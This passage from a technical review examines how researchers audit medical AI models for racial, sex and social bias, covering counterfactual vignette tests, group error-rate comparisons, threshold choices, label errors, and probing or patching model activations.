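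The averages for Black and White patients combine very different rates for men and women. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers. Since White patients overall received one 25% of the time, White men must have received one about 50% of the time. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis for Black patients were 0.48 times those for White patients, which implies a rate of about 32% for Black men. Black women must then have received the diagnosis about 92% of the time to bring the Black average up to 62%. The same steps give rough rates for the other groups, rounded here to the nearest 5%.

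| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 50% | 0% |
| Black | 30% | 90% |
| Latine | 95% | 50% |
| Asian | 15% | 15% |

On these figures, the sixfold odds ratio comes entirely from women. Black men were less likely than White men to receive a depression diagnosis, so no simple stereotype about race would predict the overall pattern.

The ten models agreed only moderately on the ambiguous cases overall, so it is odd that none of them ever diagnosed depression in a White woman when they did so for about half of White men. This is worth checking because an imbalance in the vignettes could produce such a pattern, just as an unlucky matching of names and applications produced a false racial gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text is identical, character for character, within each matched pair. They have published all the vignettes, so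 anyone can check whether it is also identical across every combination of race and sex.

Random variation between runs is not a plausible explanation for the 37-point gap between Black and White patients. McCalla and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which makes answers nearly repeatable, but they don't report how often a model's diagnosis changed between identical runs. In their closest check, they gave 192 vignettes to eight of the ten configurations at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and 97.5% of the diagnoses were the same at both. Half of those vignettes were clear cases, where answers hardly ever vary, so the disagreement on ambiguous cases could be about 5%, which is too little to produce the gap.

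A more serious limit is that all the ambiguous vignettes describe one kind of patient. The confidence intervals are narrow (5.13 to 7.24 for the Black–White odds ratio) because the models gave thousands of answers about that kind of patient, but these intervals do not measure how much the ratio would vary across other eating-disorder cases. The prompt also named depression and anorexia among its examples of acceptable replies, which may have steered the models towards those answers.

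More capable models were not reliably less biased. The Black–White odds ratio for depression was lowest (2.69) in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, and highest (11.72) in Mistral Large.

### Other psychiatric decisions

Pendse and colleagues tested psychiatric diagnosis on a wider range of cases. They altered names, pronouns and descriptors across 39 demographic groups in 97 psychiatric training cases, according to Young and Matthews. The cases come from the American Psychiatric Association and have reference diagnoses, so a tester can check whether answers are correct as well as whether they differ between groups. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan report that the audit found both differences between groups and mismatches with the reference diagnoses. Some of the models' answers were diagnoses that psychiatry's current manual has dropped, such as paranoid schizophrenia.

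The small 2025 study *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* suggested that bias may also be larger in treatment plans than in diagnoses. According to McCalla and colleagues' summary, the models proposed worse treatment plans whether the case stated the patient's race or only implied it. A test that asks only for a diagnosis, like McCalla and colleagues' own, would miss bias in treatment plans.

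In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons between models and clinicians. They studied diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician gives too much weight to a past trauma and too little to the patient's symptoms. One vignette described obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and the other a substance use disorder. Some versions added a serious car accident or a sexual assault that happened after the symptoms began. No version contained enough evidence to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This works as a counterfactual test in which the detail that changes is a life event instead of a protected attribute.

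The team gave the vignettes to 232 mental health professionals and, in January 2025, to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3. Each model answered each version 20 times. When the OCD patient had been sexually assaulted, 46% of the professionals and 91% of the model answers chose OCD as the main diagnosis. All of the models' errors came from Llama 3.

Respondents also rated how likely each diagnosis was, from 1 to 7. For the OCD patient, the models' average rating for PTSD was about 1 without trauma and between 5.1 and 6.0 after a sexual assault. The professionals' average after an assault was 5.8, compared with 5.7 for the models. Some increase is reasonable, because trauma does make PTSD more likely, but a rise of four or five points is hard to justify when the symptoms fit a different diagnosis. The models therefore look about as biased as clinicians on these ratings,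 although they look much less biased on the other question.

The comparison with clinicians also has a statistical weakness, because the significance tests treat twenty runs of one model as independent even though they are much more alike than twenty people are. The study shows how four models handled two cases, but it can't support a general ranking of models and clinicians.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan's ADHD study, in which GPT-4o assigned a gender to descriptions of symptoms, shows how much a test's wording can affect its results. For combined symptoms of inattention and hyperactivity, 93% of the model's gendered answers were "women" when the options were "women" and "men". When the options were first names, 61% were women's names, the same as the share of women in the clinical sample used for comparison. For inattentive symptoms alone, switching to first names lowered the share from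 80% to 38.5%, so the skew shifted from women to men.

The order of the options, rather than the type of cue, may explain these differences. The prompts with explicit labels always listed "women" before "men", while the prompts with names always listed the man's name first. A preference for the first option would therefore produce the same pattern as a reaction to the labels. The task also differs from diagnosis, because the model chose a gender to fit a symptom instead of deciding whether a particular man or woman had ADHD.

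### Pain

Pain treatment is a good subject for a bias test because US studies have found for decades that patients from racial minorities receive less of it than White patients. Pain also has no objective marker, so treatment decisions depend on judgment. Models that copy the disparity would be expected to rate a Black patient's pain lower or offer weaker drugs.

Young and Matthews ran their tests from 5 to 7 November 2026 on 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open-weight model released the month before. They ran some models with reasoning both on and off, or at two levels of numerical precision, giving 24 configurations. Each case appeared with eight identities (four races and two sexes), signalled either by a label such as "Black woman" or by a name. The researchers compared each patient with a White man who had the same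 case. Where the service allowed it, they used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, for both versions.

The main evidence comes from 50 cases in Q-Pain, a set that a clinical expert wrote to test for bias. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10, then decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. Of the study's 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons, and none remained significant after it. A less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration and outcome, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. For instance, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

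On the Q-Pain cases, equivalence tests of the pain ratings ruled out any difference larger than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions are less certain, because the data could rule out only differences above about 16 percentage points. In some models, the study could have missed a gap of 10 percentage points in who receives an opioid, which would matter a great deal to patients.

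The cases may also have been too clear-cut for a demographic cue to change the answers. The clinical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's pain ratings. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain, the White man was offered an opioid at least 95% of the time. The reference answer in all 50 cases is a low-dose opioid, so the set can't show whether race affects decisions in cases where opioids should be withheld.

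The researchers caught two errors that would have made their results misleading. In a pilot, the vignettes included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. Such a test would find no bias because the models aren't assessing the pain themselves. Later, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The gap came mostly from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men, and almost disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh. If they had used only one name per group, the researchers could have mistaken a reaction to that name for a bias between groups.

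How often the high dose was recommended varied far more between models than between patients. On the same cases, with the patient explicitly labelled as a White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose 6% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 93% of the time.

### Answers that change when any detail is added

Some audits report high rates of change because they compare a case with demographic information to one without it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. Six models changed 1,097 of their 5,400 answers, or 20.3%, from the ones they gave to the original questions.

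This figure does not measure racial or sex bias. The openings did not always fit the question. One version began with a 45-year-old White man and continued with a 25-year-old woman who had double vision, and another opening preceded a question about statistics. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which allows considerable random variation, and the paper gives no rate of change for identical prompts, although the researchers had run each question ten times. The reported rates are also inconsistent. Every model answered the same number of questions, so the six models' individual rates should average 20.3%, but they average 36%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

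*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) dealt with noise much better. The researchers tested ten open models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. The models assigned each child an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5, with instructions to ignore race, language, insurance and similar facts. To check for noise, the researchers ran every case five times before testing for bias. Seven models gave identical answers each time and two nearly did, but one was so unstable that they excluded it.

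They then added one line of background to each case and compared the model's answers with and without it. The share of answers that changed when the line was demographic ranged from 5% in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained for triage to 72% in MedGemma 27B Text, a medical model. But a line saying that the patient is White also changes the answer, so these rates combine the effect of the patient's group with the effect of extra text. The table gives a fairer measure for the original Qwen2.5-7B by comparing two lines of the same kind.

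| Line added | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding "White" had nearly the same effect as adding "Black", so most of the model's apparent sensitivity to race was a reaction to the extra line. The model did respond to language and housing, rating children as more urgent if they needed an interpreter or were homeless, and less urgent if they had a stable home. Nurses might defend some of this as caution, but the instructions ruled it out.

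Young and Matthews describe a triage audit in which Jarrett and colleagues checked the models' priorities against patients' outcomes. It also found larger effects for social circumstances than for race. Homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. The two audits differ on which patients the housing effect harms, but both suggest that a test limited to race and sex can miss larger biases.

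### Why the results conflict

Noise can explain some of the conflict. It probably explains much of the 20.3% in the MedQA study, and the extra text explains much of the rest. Noise can't explain the difference between the eating-disorder and pain studies, because the gaps in the first are far larger than the models' instability and the second could have detected gaps of that size. Statistical correction doesn't explain the difference either. The strict correction in the pain study removed differences of about 0.15 points in pain ratings and 10 points in opioid offers, whereas the gap in depression diagnoses between Black and White patients was 37 points.

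Changes in the models may not fully explain the different results, because the same model can show a large bias in one task and none that is detectable in another. Both 2026 studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It was one of the ten configurations with a racial bias in depression diagnoses, but in the pain study its ratings for each group were within a tenth of a point of those for White men. It chose the high dose for about a third of White men, so it could have chosen it more or less often for other groups, but the tests ruled out gaps of more than 10 points. The pain study used many newer models, which may still be less biased overall. Earlier pain tests fit this idea. Q-Pain found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while a later study of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found none. But nobody has published a repeat of the eating-disorder test on newer models.

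Both studies stated the patient's race and sex outright, and the pain study found no disadvantage with names either, so the type of cue does not explain why the results differ. The eating-disorder vignettes opened with a full social profile, including income, English proficiency and home area, while the pain cases gave only age, race and sex. A long profile might lead a model to treat identity as relevant to the answer, but neither study tested the effect of this difference.

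Case ambiguity is the best-supported explanation, because McCalla and colleagues varied it within one study while keeping the models, cues and question the same. The bias appeared only in the ambiguous cases. This may be because, at a low temperature, a cue that slightly shifts the probabilities can change nearly every answer when two diagnoses are about equally likely, but almost none when one is much more likely.

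The same mechanism explains why the type of output mattered in the trauma study. Trauma raised the PTSD ratings of all four models, but a forced choice changes only when one diagnosis overtakes another. For the OCD patient who had been sexually assaulted, Llama 3 rated OCD only half a point above PTSD, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 points in the other models. Llama 3 was the only model that ever chose PTSD. A forced choice can hide a bias in clear cases and exaggerate it in borderline ones. McCalla and colleagues suspect that their single-diagnosis format exaggerated bias in borderline cases, but they did not ask for ratings as a comparison.

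The pain study offers some evidence that ambiguity alone is not enough to produce bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Ministral 3 14B chose the high opioid dose for about half of the White men, and the study ruled out gaps of more than 10 points between White men and any other group in that decision. The evidence is limited because an average of 50% could mean that a model is uncertain about every case, or that it always chooses the high dose in half of the cases and never in the rest.

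No one knows why race would sway a borderline psychiatric diagnosis but not a borderline opioid dose. McCalla and colleagues suggest that models learn historical patterns of diagnosis, which fits the shift away from anorexia in Black and Latine patients, whose anorexia clinicians have under-diagnosed. But it doesn't explain the shift towards depression in Black patients, because the research they cite finds that clinicians tend to miss depression in these patients and diagnose schizophrenia instead. Young and Matthews conjecture that companies' safety training makes models careful with explicit racial labels. That would explain why the few significant differences in their study favoured Black patients and appeared only with labels, but they did not test it. Running both sets of cases on the same current models, with repeated runs and a rating for every possible diagnosis, would distinguish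 between most of these explanations.

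## Comparing error rates between groups of real patients

A counterfactual test misses errors that arise when people from different groups describe the same illness differently. For example, frequent use of "I" and "me" is a well-known sign of depression. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* linked these words to psychiatric symptoms in young people's messages, but female users also wrote them more often than male users. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between such pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean patients, possibly because Korean speakers often leave pronouns out. A model that relies on these words could overestimate symptoms in one group and overlook them in another. Changing "woman" to "man" in the text would not reveal either error, because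 the use of "I" and "me" would stay the same. To find such errors, testers have to check the model's answers for real patients in each group separately.

### Measuring the gap

The tester needs patients who already have a diagnosis or questionnaire score and whose records state their group. The model makes a prediction for each patient, and the tester compares detection and false-alarm rates between groups, the two rates used in equalized odds. Ideally, the tester decides how large a gap is acceptable before seeing the results. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, preregistered limits of 0.05 for the equalized odds gap and 0.03 for the gap in how often models rated patients as less urgent than they were.

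Two groups' error rates almost always differ a little by chance, so the gap needs a confidence interval. The usual method is to draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the gap. The middle 95% of the gaps from 1,000 of these samples form the interval. Each sample has to keep a patient's records together, because a model that misreads one of a patient's X-rays will often misread the others.

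*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating every image as independent can produce false findings of racial bias. The researchers shuffled the recorded races among patients with chest X-rays, so no real racial difference remained, and then tested for a gap in false alarms. When they resampled patients, 5% of the tests were significant at the 5% level, as expected, compared with 52% when they treated every image as independent.

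### Depression in interviews and short recordings

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested two models on 186 interviews from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Of the people interviewed, 23 of the 85 women and 19 of the 101 men had depression according to their PHQ-8 scores. Mental-RoBERTa, a small model pretrained on mental-health text, detected 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men. GPT-4o-mini, which was given one labelled interview as an example, detected 81% and 74%.

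The paper's fairness score is 1 minus the gap in detection rates between women and men, so it doesn't account for false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored a reassuring 0.93, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of healthy people it correctly clears) was 79% for women and 69% for men. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of healthy women and 36% of healthy men, and that it also missed a larger share of ill men than ill women.

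Junias and colleagues report a highly significant difference in balanced accuracy (p < 0.001), but their test compares 20 repeated runs on largely the same people. It therefore measures how much the model varies, not how much the gap would change with other patients. With 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, a rough 95% interval for the 7-point gap in detection runs from 18 points in favour of men to 32 points in favour of women. The interval for the false-alarm gap also includes zero.

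The figures for race are even less reliable. Mental-RoBERTa detected depression in none of the three depressed Hispanic participants, so one correct answer would have raised the detection rate from 0% to 33%.

The same study shows that a model can close the gap between groups without becoming useful, so a gap means little without the underlying error rates. After the team retrained Mental-RoBERTa with a penalty for differences between groups, the model detected at least 98% of depressed people in every racial group, but it did so by flagging nearly everyone, including about 85% of the people without depression. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found a similar problem in models that write X-ray reports. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps in quality by race and age, but its overall scores were less than half those of the paper's own model.

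*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) compared results by age, gender and language. People in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam recorded themselves talking about something they were looking forward to. Seven older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, then predicted from the transcripts whether each speaker had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. MentalBERT's accuracy differed by about 20 points between men and women, but age generally made more difference than gender.

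These gaps are weak evidence too. The transcripts averaged only about 30 words. Each experiment used 208 of them and kept 15% for testing, or about 31 transcripts, roughly 16 from each gender. Three more correct answers for one gender would produce a gap of about 20 percentage points. Perez-Toro and colleagues averaged five runs, which helps somewhat, but their significance tests compare ways of balancing the data rather than groups of people.

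*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tests newer models on psychiatric screening. GPT-4.1 Mini was generally the most accurate at identifying anxiety, depression and PTSD in both White and non-White patients. GPT-5 Mini and LLaMA3 were better at detecting whether a patient had any disorder. The study's tests by age compare models within each age group, so they don't show whether a model performs worse for one age group than another.

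A 2024 evaluation of ten models, from TinyLlama to GPT-4, used texts from eight datasets. Because demographic data was lacking, the researchers added a phrase to each text about the writer's race, religion or other characteristics. They reported equalized odds scores, where 0 means equal error rates across groups. In detecting stress from Reddit posts, GPT-4 scored 39% and the much smaller MentalRoBERTa scored 8%. Every text appeared with every phrase, so the groups differed only in the phrase added. Although it reported error rates, the study was therefore a counterfactual test and could not show whether a model misreads the way a group actually writes.

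### When the signs of depression differ by race

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) analysed Facebook posts and depression scores from 868 Americans, with equal numbers of Black and White participants matched by age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with depression severity. Five topics of negative emotion, such as worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with depression only in White participants.

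The team then trained models on one group's posts to predict depression scores and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, while one of 0.13 accounts for less than 2%. A model trained only on Black participants did no better for them, so having too few Black people in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Rai told Penn Today that Black people's patterns may take more data to learn, or that stigma may keep signs of depression off social media.

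De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting may matter more than the language. Facebook posts are public and short, and people who face prejudice may save such disclosures for private conversations. He also argued that newer models, trained on far more text, might detect signs that BERT missed. The interview study slightly supports this view, as GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy was 84% for African American participants and 66% for White participants, though only nine of the African American participants had depression. Rai and colleagues' result therefore applies to public posts and older methods, but it shows that collecting equal amounts of data from each group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

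### Poor ranking and badly placed thresholds

Many models give each patient a score and flag everyone above a threshold. These models can fail a group in two ways. They may rank its members badly, so that people with the condition don't reliably score higher than people without it. Or they may rank them well but score the whole group too high or too low, so that a threshold shared with other groups flags too many or too few of them.

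The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves its AUROC unchanged.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model flags everyone who scores above 1. Group B's scores are 0.5 higher than group A's throughout. In group C, the condition raises the average score by 1 instead of 2.

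| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score without the condition | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average score with the condition | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection rate | 84% | 93% | 50% |

Group B has almost twice as many false alarms as group A, even though the model ranks patients equally well in both groups. Raising B's threshold to 1.5 gives group B exactly the same error rates as A. No threshold can do the same for group C. Lowering C's threshold to 0 raises its detection rate to 84%, but also its false-alarm rate to 50%. Group C needs a better model or better information about its patients.

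Rai and colleagues' finding resembles group C, because predictions that hardly correlate with depression cannot rank people well. A smartphone-based anxiety model in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* looks more like a threshold problem. Its AUROC was similar for younger and older people (0.66 and 0.64), but its accuracy was 50% for younger people and 70% for older people. With 48 people in the younger group and 47 in the older group, the difference in accuracy was not significant.

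### Chest X-rays: similar ranking, different error rates

Lotfinia and colleagues looked for both problems on a much larger scale. They trained a simple classifier on each of nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. Each of the 117 models used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of true cases in a validation set. Two datasets, each from one US hospital, recorded race. The gaps below are between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values.

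| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant false-alarm gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Median false-alarm gap | 12 points | 6 points |

When the team pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial gap in AUROC. The racial mix varied by hospital, with every Hispanic patient coming from MIMIC-CXR and most Asian patients from CheXpert, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

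The models may rank some groups less accurately than others even though no AUROC gap was statistically significant. At the MIMIC-CXR hospital, a gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so a real gap of 0.05 could easily have been missed. False-alarm rates are easier to estimate because they are calculated from X-rays without a given finding, which are the majority.

Better evidence for a threshold problem is that groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have lower detection rates. At the MIMIC-CXR hospital, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest detection rate in 60 models, compared with the 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false-alarm rate of 13% and a median detection rate of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. If the scores were normally distributed, these rates would give an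 AUROC of about 0.78 or 0.79 for both groups, with White patients scoring about half a standard deviation higher, which is almost the same as the difference between groups A and B. A radiologist who relied on these models would get fewer false alarms for young Hispanic patients than for young White patients, but no warning for about half of the young Hispanic patients' true findings.

The choice of encoder made little difference to the false-alarm gap. Within hospitals, the median gap was 9.2 points for the public encoders, 9.6 for encoders that the team pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and 9.3 for an untrained encoder with random weights. The gap therefore probably comes from the classifiers' training data or from differences between the patients' images, rather than from what the encoders had learned.

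Within hospitals, however, 64 of the 117 models had a significant AUROC gap between age groups, so adjusting thresholds would not be enough to make those models perform equally well across age groups.

### A separate threshold for each group

If the problem is the threshold, the simplest remedy is to give each group its own threshold, which doesn't require retraining. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose thresholds that equalise error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it works.

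Separate thresholds require a reliable record of each patient's group at the time of the decision. They also require a rule for people whose race is missing or falls outside the categories. Lotfinia and colleagues left these people out of their racial comparisons. Each group must also include enough people with the condition. Estimating a detection rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 of them. The interview study had only nine depressed African Americans, which gives a margin of about 26 points.

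Developers must also choose which of the two error rates to equalise, because one threshold per group usually can't equalise both. In *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues (2024) interviewed clinicians about models that assess violence risk and models that recognise depression in notes, and concluded that improving a less relevant fairness measure can do more harm than good.

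The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group. With thresholds of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B, the model flags a patient who scores 1.2 if the record lists group A, but not if it lists group B. The model therefore fails a counterfactual test by design. US law also forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races on hiring tests.

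Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups. If 20% of each group has the condition, a person with a score of 1.2 has a 27% chance of having it in group A but only a 12% chance in group B. The separate thresholds both correspond to a 20% chance, so people with equal risk are classified the same way.

The case for separate thresholds depends on the condition being equally common in both groups. If 10% of group A and 23% of group B have it, the shared threshold of 1 corresponds to a 10% chance in both groups. With separate thresholds, the model would flag people in group A at a 10% chance but people in group B only at 23%, so some people in B would be denied help that people in A at the same risk would get. Unequal error rates alone therefore don't justify separate thresholds. In mental health, the true rates are often disputed.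 ICREA's *Beyond stereotypes* describes models that predicted depression more often in women, people with lower incomes and White people. It treats this pattern as a stereotype, but at least part of the difference for women matches survey estimates.

Thresholds based on something other than race can avoid the objection. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by William Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

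### Wrong labels and small groups

All of these calculations assume that the recorded diagnoses are correct. If clinicians missed some diagnoses, a model can look better than it is when it misses the same people, and worse when it finds them. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have a condition and that clinicians recorded only 150 of them. A model with group A's error rates flags 42 of the 50 undiagnosed people, and the study counts all 42 as false alarms. This raises the measured false-alarm rate from 16% to 20% and lowers the measured AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. If a developer responded by raising this group's threshold, the model would miss more people in a group that clinicians already under-diagnose.

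In the X-ray study, Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the label did not mention it. If radiologists mention minor findings less often for some groups, part of the false-alarm gap comes from omissions in their reports.

Diagnosis codes can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* checked how well codes and recorded complaints identified visits for suicide and self-harm among 3,828 emergency encounters. The AUROC was 0.90 for girls, 0.82 for boys and 0.68 for Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12.

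Questionnaires avoid clinicians' judgments but can be less accurate for some groups of patients. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* compared a self-report depression scale with clinicians' ratings. In people with alexithymia, who have difficulty recognising and describing their feelings, the scale's AUROC was 0.35, which is worse than chance. The studies by Junias, Perez-Toro and Rai all used questionnaire scores as labels. If Rai's questionnaire measured depression less accurately in Black participants, every model would have appeared less accurate for them, even one that detected depression perfectly from their posts.

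Small groups make estimates less precise and gaps between groups look larger. The difference between the best and worst of several groups can't be negative, so it averages more than zero even if the model performs equally well for every group. In the MIMIC-CXR data, chance alone would produce a typical racial gap in AUROC of 0.046, compared with the observed 0.060. Mental-health studies often have far fewer patients. The video interviews in *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026) included four African American participants, and one test set in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* had two Black patients and one Asian patient. Merging such groups into "non-White" gives a narrower interval, but it can hide that a model works well for Asian patients and badly for Black patients.

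## Looking for demographic information inside the model

Counterfactual tests and error rates are based on a model's outputs. Anyone who can download a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text or image. Activations can reveal whether the model has encoded a patient's race or sex, even when the record never states it. Testing whether that information changes the model's answers takes a different experiment. Outsiders can't see the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.2, so most of this research uses open-weight models, usually small ones.

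### Reading an attribute with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as race, from a model's activations. Language models process text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. To build a probe, a tester runs many patients' notes through the model and saves the activations from one layer, which gives a long list of numbers, h, for each note. The tester then fits a logistic regression to the recorded races:

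P(Black) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the language model. Finally, the tester applies the probe to new patients. Each patient's notes must all go into either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising individuals.

A high score can still mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the model. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training the probe on a control task with random labels. The paper's probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. The paper defined selectivity as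 the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task, but the neural network did almost as well on labels that ELMo could not have encoded. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task as too unlike real language, because it always gives "love" the same label, whereas in real text the word can be a noun or a verb.

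Control tasks need some adapting for patients, because if every patient had a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new patients and the control would be uninformative. The labels have to depend on something that recurs across patients, as words recur across sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, to check that the probe uses more than the position. A clinical version could shuffle the recorded races among patients with the same diagnosis. If a probe predicted the shuffled races as well as the real ones, it would be using the diagnosis, not the race.

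### Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the model encodes the information. A model has to represent people's sex to predict pronouns, but that representation may not affect its diagnoses. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe of Llama 3.2 3B's activations could distinguish, well above chance, whether a man's or a woman's name appeared at the end of a prompt, yet the name had no effect on the model's outputs.

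Researchers test whether a model uses an attribute by changing its activations while it runs and seeing whether the answer changes. They can add a pattern associated with the attribute (steering), remove it (ablation) or copy in activations from another prompt (patching). They should also check that the text stays fluent and that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct encodes a patient's sex and race. When the researchers asked the model to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. They then ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and copied the activations for "Male" into the first prompt, at the disease's name. Doing this at a single middle layer, with the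 activations at least doubled, made every invented patient male and changed little else. Activations for the word "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer worked too. The "prostate" activations also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs.

Information about race was more spread out across the layers. Patching affected race at both early and middle layers, but patching a single layer never had as strong an effect as it did for sex. Patching 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better, but still did not give the same control over race as over sex.

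The team also used patching as a counterfactual test in which the text stays the same. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. After they removed gendered words from the text, the model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones. The gap between Black and White activations was 8.25 points. Stating the identity in the prompt instead gave gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 points for race. The patched racial gap varied by several points across four wordings of the question, so it may not really be larger than the gap from stating race in the prompt.

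Strong activation does not reliably show that a model uses the information either. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three models to guess patients' race from clinical sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Neurons (individual units in the network) associated with Asian countries and languages were consistently active, while those associated with explicit words such as "Asian" were not. But when Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of each set of neurons, reversing the ones for explicit words changed the answers more and corrected about 80% of the errors. They did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

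### A race feature in clinical notes

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

z = φ(Wh + b), h ≈ W′z + b′

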